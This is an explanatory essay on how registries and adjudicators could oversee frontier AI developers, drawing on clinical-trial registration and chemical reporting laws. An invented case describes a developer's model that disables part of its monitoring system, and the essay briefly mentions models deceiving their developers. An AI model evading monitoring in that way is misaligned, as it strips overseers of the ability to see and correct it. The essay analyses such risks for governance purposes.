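# Registries and adjudicators in the oversight of advanced AI

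## What a registry does and what an adjudicator does

Governments oversee risky industries through two broad kinds of body. A registry receives information that the law requires, checks at most that it is complete, and publishes or stores it without ruling on its merits. An adjudicator decides whether a document or a company's behaviour meets a standard, and its decision has consequences for the party it judges, such as a fine, an order, a refusal or the loss of a permit. In medicine, for example, a public database of clinical trials is mostly a registry, while an agency that decides whether a drug may be sold is an adjudicator.

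*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces registries back to the tax maps and compulsory surnames of early states, and to the rolls of medieval guilds. Such registries let officials see who owned what and whom to tax. Part of the debate over advanced AI in late 2026 is whether the companies that build the most capable models should only have to tell the state what they are doing, or whether some body should also judge what they say and do.

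### The models, their makers and what outsiders can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California and New York define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page states that the total includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to, and a "large" one had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Rules like these that determine who must file are entry thresholds. They are proxies, because danger is harder to measure than computing operations. The department must recommend each year whether to change California's thresholds.

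A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. It covers what the developer tests for, which results would cause concern, and how the developer would respond. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

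Outsiders know far less about these models than their developers do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on in-house tests. Some of this is ordinary trade secrecy, but Hadfield argues that AI is an unusual case. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science. But academic and public-sector researchers cannot rebuild a frontier model, and no settled theory predicts what the next one will be able to do.

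The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. When a product is on sale, users complain, researchers probe it and reporters write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals. The versions that staff use also often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems.

Legislators face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Much of the case for registries rests on this dilemma, because a duty to file produces evidence before anyone has settled how dangerous the models are.

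### Seven steps

Oversight is easier to understand in steps. Suppose a company files one sentence: "We tested the model for hacking ability, and the risk is low."

| Step | What officials do with the sentence |
|---|---|
| Receive | Accept it from any company above the entry threshold |
| Check completeness | Confirm that the boxes for tests and results have something in them |
| Publish | Put it on a website, or store it for officials only |
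| Verify | Find out whether the tests took place and gave that result |
| Evaluate | Judge whether the tests were good enough and the remaining risk acceptable |
| Decide | Rule that the company met the standard or failed it |
| Sanction | Fine the company, order a change, or refuse or withdraw permission |

A pure registry stops after publishing information. An adjudicator has to reach a decision, and a careful one first verifies and evaluates the information, which another office may have collected.

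Few real bodies are purely a registry or purely an adjudicator. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) surveys registers in several industries and shows that they do very different things. It describes the EU's database of high-risk AI systems as mainly a contact directory, with the safety duties elsewhere in the same law. The US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, but its inspectors also confirm what those organisations disclosed, and officials run background checks on key people. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, officials also evaluate the safety data that companies register, and substances of high concern need special authorisation.

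A registry entry can carry legal weight even if nobody has judged it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contrasts two kinds of property register. Under the Torrens system of land title, registration itself creates the owner's title, good against almost everyone. Registering a lender's claim on personal property instead protects an existing claim and sets its rank against rival claims. For an AI registry, it therefore matters a great deal what, if anything, a company is barred from doing until its model is registered.

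Governments can also split the steps among institutions. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports and the attorney general enforces the law. Such a split depends on referral, in which the body that holds the information passes a case to one that can decide it. Some proposals would give verification and evaluation to an independent verification organisation, a private body that government licenses to audit or certify developers.

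### Judging a statement and judging behaviour

An adjudicator may judge content, conduct or both. It judges content by asking whether what the company wrote is true and whether it is good enough, and conduct by comparing what the company did with what it had to do.

California's law has a rule about conduct and a rule about content. The first requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The second forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law leaves the quality of the framework largely to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

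Johnston's group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In May 2026 the company published a framework that committed it to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its major releases since then, while OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. An official could rule on that dispute without any opinion on how dangerous the models are. The official would still have to determine whether the framework required OpenAI to publish the tiers or only to assign them, and then ask the company for anything it had not published.

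Content and conduct overlap when a company makes statements about its own behaviour. The statement "We ran every test we promised" is content, but whether it is true depends only on the company's conduct.

### One case, two bodies

Larkfield, an invented developer, files a framework in January and promises in it that before its staff use a new frontier model for research, it will test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks unaided and whether the model tries to evade its monitoring. In April Larkfield reports that the risk from internal use is low. In June a model that its researchers have used since March disables part of the monitoring system, and an engineer leaks a message to a newspaper suggesting that nobody ran the tests.

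When Larkfield files its framework in January, a clerk at the registry compares it with a list of required headings, finds something under each and puts the document online. The public now knows what Larkfield promised, and an employee or a rival can later hold the company to it. But no official has asked whether the tests could detect the danger. An adjudicator with power over content would ask, and might send the framework back or forbid internal use until Larkfield improved it. If the adjudicator published a ruling, the public would learn from it what was wrong with the plan. An adjudicator with power only over conduct would have nothing to do yet.

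In April the clerk checks that the risk report has been filed and includes a summary. If the rules keep such reports confidential, as California's do, the public learns nothing. Otherwise, it learns that Larkfield calls the risk low. The clerk can't learn much more from a summary alone, and Kwon and Casper note that California and New York ask for summaries but not the underlying test data. An adjudicator could demand the logs or run the tests itself, and find the gap two months before the incident. It might not think to look, though, because an agency with many filings is unlikely to start with a report of low risk.

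A registry can expose quite a lot without judging anything if the questions on its form are concrete. If the form has a box for the date each promised test finished, Larkfield must leave the box blank or lie, and a completeness check catches the blank. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) suggests questions nearly as concrete: how long models run without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the company has stress-tested its safeguards.

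After the June incident, Larkfield has to work out whether it must report. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a statute defines which events qualify, and a registry can count on receiving reports only of those events. California's definition covers loss of control if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer if that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that the June incident was neither. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a real hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law.

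Suppose Larkfield does report. California's statute requires four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. None of them concerns the promised tests. A registry like this would add the incident to an annual report of anonymised, aggregated figures, so the public would learn that an incident had occurred but not which company was involved. An alert official who compared the January promise, the April report and the newspaper story would see the problem and could refer the case, which is the most the registry can do.

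The adjudicator opens an investigation. It orders Larkfield to hand over its test records and hears the defence, perhaps that the model was only an update of one the company had already tested. It then decides separately whether Larkfield skipped tests it had promised and whether "low risk" was false or misleading. The answers can differ, because an untested model may really have been low-risk in April. Larkfield would then have broken its promise but made a claim that happened to be true. If the adjudicator rules against Larkfield, the company pays a fine or loses permission to use the model, and the public gets an official account of what happened, though probably late and only if the adjudicator publishes its reasons. People could learn less from a quiet settlement than they did from the newspaper.

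With no adjudicator behind the registry, everything after the filing depends on outsiders. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, makes that complaint about California's law. The law has an enforcer, but the paper argues that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Other companies may not have an engineer who is willing to talk, as Larkfield did.

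### The first proposals for an AI registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023), published four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, argued that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose. It proposed national registries for models near or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. Governments would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and a developer that filed deceptively would at least lose its registration.

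Looking back in 2026, Hadfield describes the plan as disclosure only, with no required tests or standards. That is true of the filing, but the plan also let officials halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, because commercial customers would have to check the registration before using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch", for use when officials detect a serious enough risk. A registry that decides whether a risk is serious enough, and suspends a model's registration on that basis, has become an adjudicator because it evaluates, decides and sanctions.

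In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis compared the AI registers that governments were building for different purposes. China based its registration threshold on an algorithm's power to sway or mobilise the public, the EU on how risky the use was, and the United States, under an executive order from President Biden, on computing power. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

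The fullest design came in September 2024 from McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. Their registry had four purposes: to let governments monitor the technology, to help them enforce rules against particular models, to inform new rules, and to build technical expertise in the public service. Developers would register a model before public deployment and revisit the entry twice a year. The entry would cover:

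- the developer, the model's functions and whether the model is open-source
- its size, its architecture, and the computing power, hardware and data behind it
- the security around it and the developer's monitoring after release
- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer had run

McKernon and colleagues left out licences and mandatory standards because they thought AI safety testing was still too immature for governments to enforce them with confidence.

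They conceded three risks. The registry would hold trade secrets and hazardous details, so they wanted it confidential, apart from a public search page showing whether a developer had registered a model. Heavy reporting could slow developers down and strain the administrators. Entries might also be inaccurate or useless unless non-compliance had consequences, so they proposed fines tied to annual turnover and a duty on customers to use only registered models. They denied that the registry was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, though they listed licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches among the things governments could later build on it.

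The Larkfield case shows two more weaknesses. A duty to register before public deployment doesn't cover a model used only inside the company, so this registry might have had no entry for the model that went wrong. And a duty to share whatever tests a company has run requires the least from companies that run the fewest tests.

### Legal exposure, expertise and capture

Two considerations that help in choosing between the designs are what a company could sue the body over and what the body's staff must know. Larkfield might sue a registry for forcing it to speak or for publishing its secrets. It could sue an adjudicator over the ruling itself, the evidence for it and the fairness of the hearing. A clerk can tell whether a form has been filled in, but judging whether Larkfield's tests were good enough takes someone who could have designed them.

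An oversight body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of the officeholders who control it, rather than its public purpose. Larkfield's lobbyists would try to influence the wording of a registry's form, but at an adjudicator they would try to influence the people who decide. A government that wanted to protect or punish the company might also try to influence those people.

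## Clinical trial registries: how filing rules are checked and enforced

ClinicalTrials.gov, the United States registry of medical studies, opened in 2000 and held entries for more than 500,000 studies by July 2024. Since 2007, federal law has required those responsible for some of these studies to register them and report the results, and has let officials fine anyone who doesn't. The registry is therefore a long record of what happens when one office collects filings and other institutions must decide whether to act on them.

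### Why researchers register trials before they start

In a typical clinical trial, researchers give one group of patients a treatment and compare them with another group who receive a placebo or the usual care. Doctors then read about the results in medical journals, and these reports can mislead them even if every published number is correct.

Trials with disappointing results may never be published. If ten teams test a drug and only the three with good results publish, a doctor who searches the literature finds three successes and no failures. The patients in the other seven trials took a risk to produce knowledge that was never shared outside those teams.

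Researchers can also publish a trial but change which outcome they present as its main one. Suppose they set out to learn whether a heart drug prevents deaths, and also record strokes, blood pressure, cholesterol and many other outcomes. The drug prevents no deaths, but blood pressure falls, so they write a paper about blood pressure. If researchers measure enough outcomes, at least one will usually look good by chance. When a useless drug is tested in 20 independent comparisons, each with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64%.

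Registration makes both problems visible. Before the first patient enrols, the researchers publish a dated entry that names the trial and its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Anyone can later check whether the trial reported its results and whether the paper used the registered outcome, without having to judge the drug itself. Larkfield's dated promise in January served the same purpose. An entry is much less useful if the researchers write it after seeing their data.

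### The path of a record

The present rules come from the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides whether a drug may be sold. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, recount that people interpreted the Act in competing ways, so outsiders could not say with confidence who had broken it. A detailed rule, in force since January 2017, tied the definition of a covered trial to particular fields on the registry's form, so outsiders can now work out from most entries whether the Act applies.

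The duty to file falls on a "responsible party", usually the sponsor (the company or institution that started the trial), though a sponsor can pass the duty to the lead investigator. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) lists research that the Act does not cover: phase 1 trials (the first small tests of a drug in people), feasibility studies of medical devices, and all research in which scientists only observe patients. By the FDA's preliminary count, fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 fell under the Act.

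A responsible party must register a trial no later than 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The entry describes the trial's purpose and design, who may take part and where, and the primary and secondary outcomes. Results are due a year after the researchers take their last measurement of the primary outcome, although a sponsor seeking approval for a product can claim a delay. The results are reported in tables, which Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial results* says cover how many patients joined and left, who they were, how they did on each outcome, and what harm they suffered. The law firm adds that these duties do not regulate how anyone designs or runs a trial.

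The National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs the registry, and its staff review submissions for missing answers, obvious errors and contradictions, such as a table in which the patient numbers don't add up. The reviewers don't have the patients' records, so they can't tell whether consistent results are true, and they don't judge the quality of the trial.

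Registry staff can do little about a filer who does the minimum. Deborah Zarin, who joined the registry in 2005, described the problem in Consilium Scientific's *Brainstorm*, a panel discussion on how to fix trial registries. If an entry is sloppy but just meets the standard, staff can nudge the sponsor, but "the sponsor can say we don't care". She thought journals, the FDA, the NIH and researchers' employers had the leverage. On the same panel, Nicholas DeVito described a vicious circle in which researchers treat registration as a formality, the poor data lead journals to take the registry less seriously, and researchers then take even less trouble.

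The power to fine belongs to the FDA, which proceeds in stages:

1. It sends a Pre-Notice, a letter that describes the apparent violation and asks the responsible party to correct it within 30 days.
2. It then looks at the record again. If it finds a violation, it issues a formal Notice of Noncompliance, posts it online and sends a copy to the NIH.
3. If the party doesn't put things right within another 30 days, the FDA can impose a fine of roughly $10,000 for each day the violation continues.

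A formal notice can concern an unregistered trial, unsubmitted information, or an entry that the filer knew was false or misleading. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a group that campaigns for research transparency, points out that the NIH can also withhold grants from parties who failed to report earlier studies.

California divides the work under its AI law in much the same way. The FDA usually has to decide only whether the Act covers a trial and whether the results are in the registry, but officials can't always tell from the public entry. Califf and colleagues explain that the FDA must first gather evidence that the Act covers the trial, which can mean consulting confidential drug applications. They also report that the FDA sometimes finds that the responsible company no longer exists.

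### Journals as gatekeepers

In 2005, two years before Congress acted, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register every clinical trial in an approved registry at or before the enrolment of the first patient. This rule is stricter than American law, which allows a team to register a fortnight after its first patient joins. Journals refuse papers from trials that break the rule, a serious penalty for people whose careers depend on publishing. To check compliance, an editor mostly has to compare the date of registration with the date the first patient enrolled.

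Many journal editors don't enforce registration rules. Blanco, Loder and colleagues studied 239 improperly registered trials submitted to *The BMJ*, a leading British medical journal, between 2019 and 2023, alongside 239 properly registered ones (*Factors Associated With Improper Clinical Trial Registration, Registration Deficiencies, and Publication Status*). They followed up the 176 improper cases from the first part of that period. Researchers had registered 145 of these trials late, by a median of six and a half months, had not registered 23 at all, and had used an unapproved registry for the other eight.

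Journals eventually published 155 of the 176. *The BMJ* published only one, but 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. About one paper in six disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* had also started asking authors whether they had registered in advance, and of 72 answers from authors who had not registered properly, 60 wrongly claimed that they had. Because Blanco and colleagues chose equal numbers of properly and improperly registered trials, their study can't be used to estimate how common improper registration is. It does show that one strict journal achieves little when rejected authors can go to a laxer one, and that checking the registry is more reliable than asking authors whether they complied.

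The AI registry that McKernon and colleagues designed could have the same weakness. It would require customers to use only registered models, but customers who want a particular model have a reason not to check carefully whether it is registered, just as editors do when they want a particular paper.

### What happened to results after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared heart research from before and after the registry opened. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later teams, and none of the earlier ones, had registered before publishing.

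One finding suggests that registration contributed to the drop. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they could have reported nearly half of the 25 trials as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The later drugs didn't face tougher competition, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo for comparison. Industry was also still involved. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and they presumably wanted positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study can't show cause. Every registered trial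 was also a later trial, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern.

The study's tables also show that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and that two of those trials published their results in 2000. At least some of these teams were therefore treating patients before there was a registry to enter. They had registered before publication, which is a weaker commitment than registering before enrolment. The study is therefore better evidence for stricter reporting as a whole than for that one rule.

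Registered outcomes restrain researchers only if somebody compares them with the published papers. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared registry entries with papers for phase III trials, the large late-stage tests of a treatment, whose main results appeared in prominent journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of the trials, the results in the registry and the paper disagreed in at least one respect. Some of these discrepancies may be slips in a table rather than switched outcomes. Still, most authors had left the two accounts of their trial inconsistent, and nobody had made them fix it.

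### Counting the missing results

Missing results are easier to detect than altered ones. In September 2019 DeVito and colleagues downloaded all 316,342 trials in the registry and used software to apply the legal definition to each entry. After excluding trials with an official delay or doubtful status, they found 4,209 with results due. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them (40.9%) on time and for 2,686 (63.8%) at all. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018, half a year after the first deadlines under the new rule.

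Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The difference seems administrative, since a large company has staff whose job is to file. Yet once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which is harder to explain as forgetfulness. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time.

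DeVito and colleagues did this without inside access. It helped that the Act holds sponsors to whatever they enter, so a sponsor that looks late because of its own mistake on the form is still in breach. The rule offers less protection against mistakes that make a trial look unfinished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who found that some researchers left completed trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid disclosing results. Any filing duty that begins when the filer declares something finished has this gap. An AI developer that decides for itself when a model counts as new, or when an event counts as an incident, can avoid filing in a similar way.

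The Oxford group behind the study still runs the audit as a public website, with data updated in November 2026. The site names sponsors with overdue results and estimates the fines that the government could have collected. The Bennett Institute writes in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance. So we are, here". Zarin thought such report cards mattered "somewhat". She said some groups at the bottom of the table don't mind their ranking because it doesn't matter to anyone who affects their working lives.

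The newest official figure is from spring 2026, when the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the Act had no results in the registry. It also said that on 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The equivalent share in DeVito and colleagues' data was 36%, so reporting may have improved. But the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the FDA used its own method and, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, didn't disclose which years it had examined. The FDA's figure also doesn't measure lateness, since a sponsor that reported three years late counts as having reported.

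Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Lawyers who advise sponsors mostly disagree. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) attribute most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible for filing. These lawyers have an interest in that explanation, but sponsors with many trials have better reporting records, which fits their account. The registry alone doesn't show whether a sponsor hid an unfavourable result or forgot to file. Someone has to ask the sponsor, and only an official with enforcement powers can insist on an answer.

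### Eight notices and no fines

The FDA has contacted very few sponsors by that route. It issued 58 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2021, according to documents that researchers obtained under freedom of information law, described in RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*. It issued its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the Act. Wicks and Clissold put the totals in April 2026 at 232 Pre-Notices and eight formal notices. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties still listed eight formal notices and no fines.

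At $10,000 a day each, fines for the 1,523 trials that DeVito and colleagues found unreported in 2019 would have cost their sponsors about $15 million a day. DeVito and colleagues concluded that poor compliance probably reflected the lack of enforcement. No one has ever paid the penalty, so a busy university department has little reason to give reporting a higher priority.

UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, issue formal notices to sponsors that ignored them, and fine those that still refused to comply, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The agency agreed to publish its Pre-Notices but declined to commit to fines, saying enforcement was at its discretion, Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported. Based on the counts above, it has sent about 35 Pre-Notices a year since April 2021. In *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of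 trial data reporting*, Russo (2026) reported that the agency warned two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. In its letter to Duchesnay, the FDA cited "potential noncompliance" over a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

Califf, a former FDA commissioner, and his co-authors from the agency defend this approach. They write that the FDA has to divide its inspectors and lawyers among many programmes and gives priority to cases that could affect public health or participants' safety. They also worry that too much attention to the FDA distracts from what universities and companies should do, since most registered studies fall outside the Act. Their main argument is that the staged letters have been "very effective" for the trials that received them. If so, the FDA has a reason to send many more. A letter costs far less than a prosecution, and outsiders have already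 identified who should receive one.

Sponsors behave differently when they are seeking FDA approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had registered 65 of the 101 trials from before the 2007 Act applied, and had posted results for 10. They had registered and posted results for all 41 trials that the Act covered, in most cases posting the results within 30 days of the drug's approval. Unpublished trials and misleading interpretations also became less common. Of the 29 older trials without a positive result, 10 had stayed unpublished and another 7 had been published with a misleading interpretation. Of the 6 such trials that the Act covered, all were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

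Six trials are few, and the study covers only drugs that won approval, so it can't show what companies did with the trials of drugs that failed. But research that the FDA requires at the time of approval follows the same pattern. Sponsors completed it for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* in July 2026. All these companies filed in the same registry, under the same Act, as the sponsors who were sent reminders about 3,000 trials in March. They also had a product they couldn't sell without the FDA's permission.

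## Chemical registers: publishing emissions, and deciding whether a substance may be sold

Drug companies reported their trials far more reliably when they needed the FDA's permission to sell something. Chemical regulation shows more closely what permission adds, because governments have tried both publication and permission on the same industry. In the United States, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) makes factories publish what they emit and leaves others to decide how to respond. The EU's REACH regulation bars a company from selling a substance until it has filed safety data, and officials can then judge both the data and the substance. The American law on selling chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), allowed most new chemicals to be sold without a ruling for four decades, until Congress required officials to rule on every one.

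### What factories report

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans living near chemical plants had no public record of what those plants released. In 1986 Congress required one, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run it since.

A facility must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten employees and handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical. UCLA IoES's *About TRI*, a short university guide, gives the usual amount as 25,000 pounds a year. It puts the list at more than 650 chemicals and the number of reporting facilities at more than 20,000. Military bases, federal prisons and national parks must report regardless of industry, according to EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Requirements*.

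For each chemical, the facility fills in what EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting* calls a Form R. It reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground, and how many it recycled, burned for energy, treated or sent elsewhere. The EPA can fine a facility for not filing, but the TRI sets no limit on emissions, so a facility can comply however much it releases.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how journalists and investors reacted to the first figures, which came out in June 1989. Newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day of the release, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, relative to the value expected from the movement of the whole market. The figures described emissions from 1987, so the release gave outsiders new information about pollution that had already happened.

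Reported emissions then fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA gave publication much of the credit.

### When silence gives a firm away

Economists have a theory of why publication puts pressure on firms. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that a firm with good news will reveal it, and that customers will then think worse of every firm that keeps quiet. This process is known as unravelling.

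Suppose three firms sell products that look alike but are worth $90, $60 and $30 to a buyer. Each firm knows the value of its own product, but buyers know only that one of each is on sale. If no firm discloses its product's value, buyers offer the average, $60, for any of them. The best firm can gain $30 by proving its quality, so it does. Buyers then lower their offer for the other two products to $45, the average of $60 and $30. The middle firm can now gain $15 by proving its quality, so it does too. Buyers then know that the last product is worth $30 and offer that, so the worst firm gains nothing by staying silent.

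If this always happened, nobody would need a law to make firms disclose. Often it doesn't, partly because a silent firm may have nothing to disclose. If the market also includes three firms that have never tested their products, which are worth $60 on average, the $90 and $60 firms still gain by disclosing. But buyers can't tell the firm with the $30 product from the three untested ones. Those four products are worth $52.50 on average, so the $30 firm earns $22.50 more by staying silent than by telling the truth. A duty to measure and file removes that advantage because the firm can no longer pass as untested.

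Unravelling also depends on whether filings are true, whether readers understand them, and whether readers can reward or punish the firm. All three conditions are harder to meet for factory pollution.

### Testing the theory on factory pollution

TRI figures are often estimates. The law lets a plant calculate its emissions from data it already has, without installing new monitors, so a plant can report lower emissions after changing only its method of calculation. Natan and Miller, in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), described some plants that had lowered their reported emissions by reclassifying on-site recycling as part of the production process, which they didn't have to report.

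In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's own monitors. The monitors did not always show the large falls that plants had claimed. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at first digits. In many sets of natural measurements, more numbers begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on up to 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the plants' reports on lead and nitric acid didn't, which suggests that some people were inventing or guessing numbers.

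Even if emissions really fell, publication may not have been the cause, because states and the federal government were tightening ordinary pollution limits at the same time. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a limit on one pollutant often captures others as well. To look for the effect of disclosure, Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* linked petroleum refineries' filings to census data on each plant and used the differences between states' rules on toxic chemicals. The 40% fall is an upper limit on what publication achieved, and nobody knows how much smaller the true effect was.

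The TRI's figures are also hard to interpret. Releases are reported in pounds, but a pound of one listed chemical can be thousands of times more toxic than a pound of another, and the harm also depends on the wind, the height of the chimney and who lives nearby. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure changes behaviour when it fits into decisions people already make and when the firm can see how they respond. One of their best examples is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County must post by the door. Diners see a single letter when choosing where to eat, and the owner of a C-grade restaurant notices when customers stay away. Few people consult an emissions database when making a comparable decision.

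The largest difficulty is that the people at risk from a factory are mostly not its customers. If the three firms sell an identical solvent at the same price and differ only in how much toxic gas reaches nearby houses, the cleanest firm gains nothing by proving that it is clean, because its customers live elsewhere and are paying for solvent. It keeps quiet, so nobody can infer anything from the other two firms' silence, and the unravelling never starts. Forcing all three to publish by law would not make their customers care.

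The neighbours do care how much a factory pollutes. In 1998, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland recount, the EPA extended reporting to several heavily polluting industries, and it published their first figures in 2000. Sanders used this change to test whether households paid attention, and concluded from house prices that they did, contrary to earlier research. The households already knew they lived near a polluter but had underestimated how much it released. However, neighbours have few good ways to act on this information. They can protest, sue, vote or move, but if they move, they bear the fall in house prices and the factory pays nothing.

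Investors can hurt a company directly by selling its shares, but most of them don't live beside the plant. Hamilton's investors were presumably predicting that other people would impose costs on the polluters through lawsuits, clean-up orders, stricter laws or lost business. If no court or legislature could impose such costs, investors would have much less reason to fear a bad figure. The main result of *Pollution as News* may therefore depend on enforcers outside the TRI, although the paper is often cited as proof that publication works without an enforcer. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that how strongly investors react also depends on the industry.

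Local newspapers seem to help reduce emissions. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, followed 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and tended to emit less. In her model, firms cut emissions in advance because coverage might put off consumers. That threat is small for a plant that sells only to other factories, and it weakens as local papers close.

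Having to publish an embarrassing total can also prompt managers to act before anyone outside the company does. To file, managers had to add up their own emissions, often for the first time. In 1988, before the first national data release, Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%.

Much of the risk from frontier AI, like the harm from factory pollution, falls on people who do no business with the company that produces it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, for example, the patients who suffer may never have been customers of the company that built the model.

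### REACH: "no data, no market"

Under REACH, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, explains that companies may sell only registered substances, and only if they deliver the information needed for safe use. A firm that withholds information about its product might get a lower price in Grossman and Milgrom's market, but in the EU it can't legally sell the product, whether or not customers care about the missing information.

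The company files a dossier that identifies the substance, lists its uses and reports tests of its effects on health and the environment. Higher tonnages require more tests. The company is responsible for the tests and their cost. This is the main difference from older chemical laws, under which governments had to find out whether a substance was dangerous.

ECHA then performs a completeness check, which under the regulation "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. Software does most of the checking, and staff manually review the parts it can't assess, such as whether a text field contains the required information. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) repeats that the manual review doesn't assess quality either. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025 and examined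 31% by hand. It issued 13,600 acceptances and 151 refusals. A company can appeal against a refusal, but ECHA reports that very few have done so.

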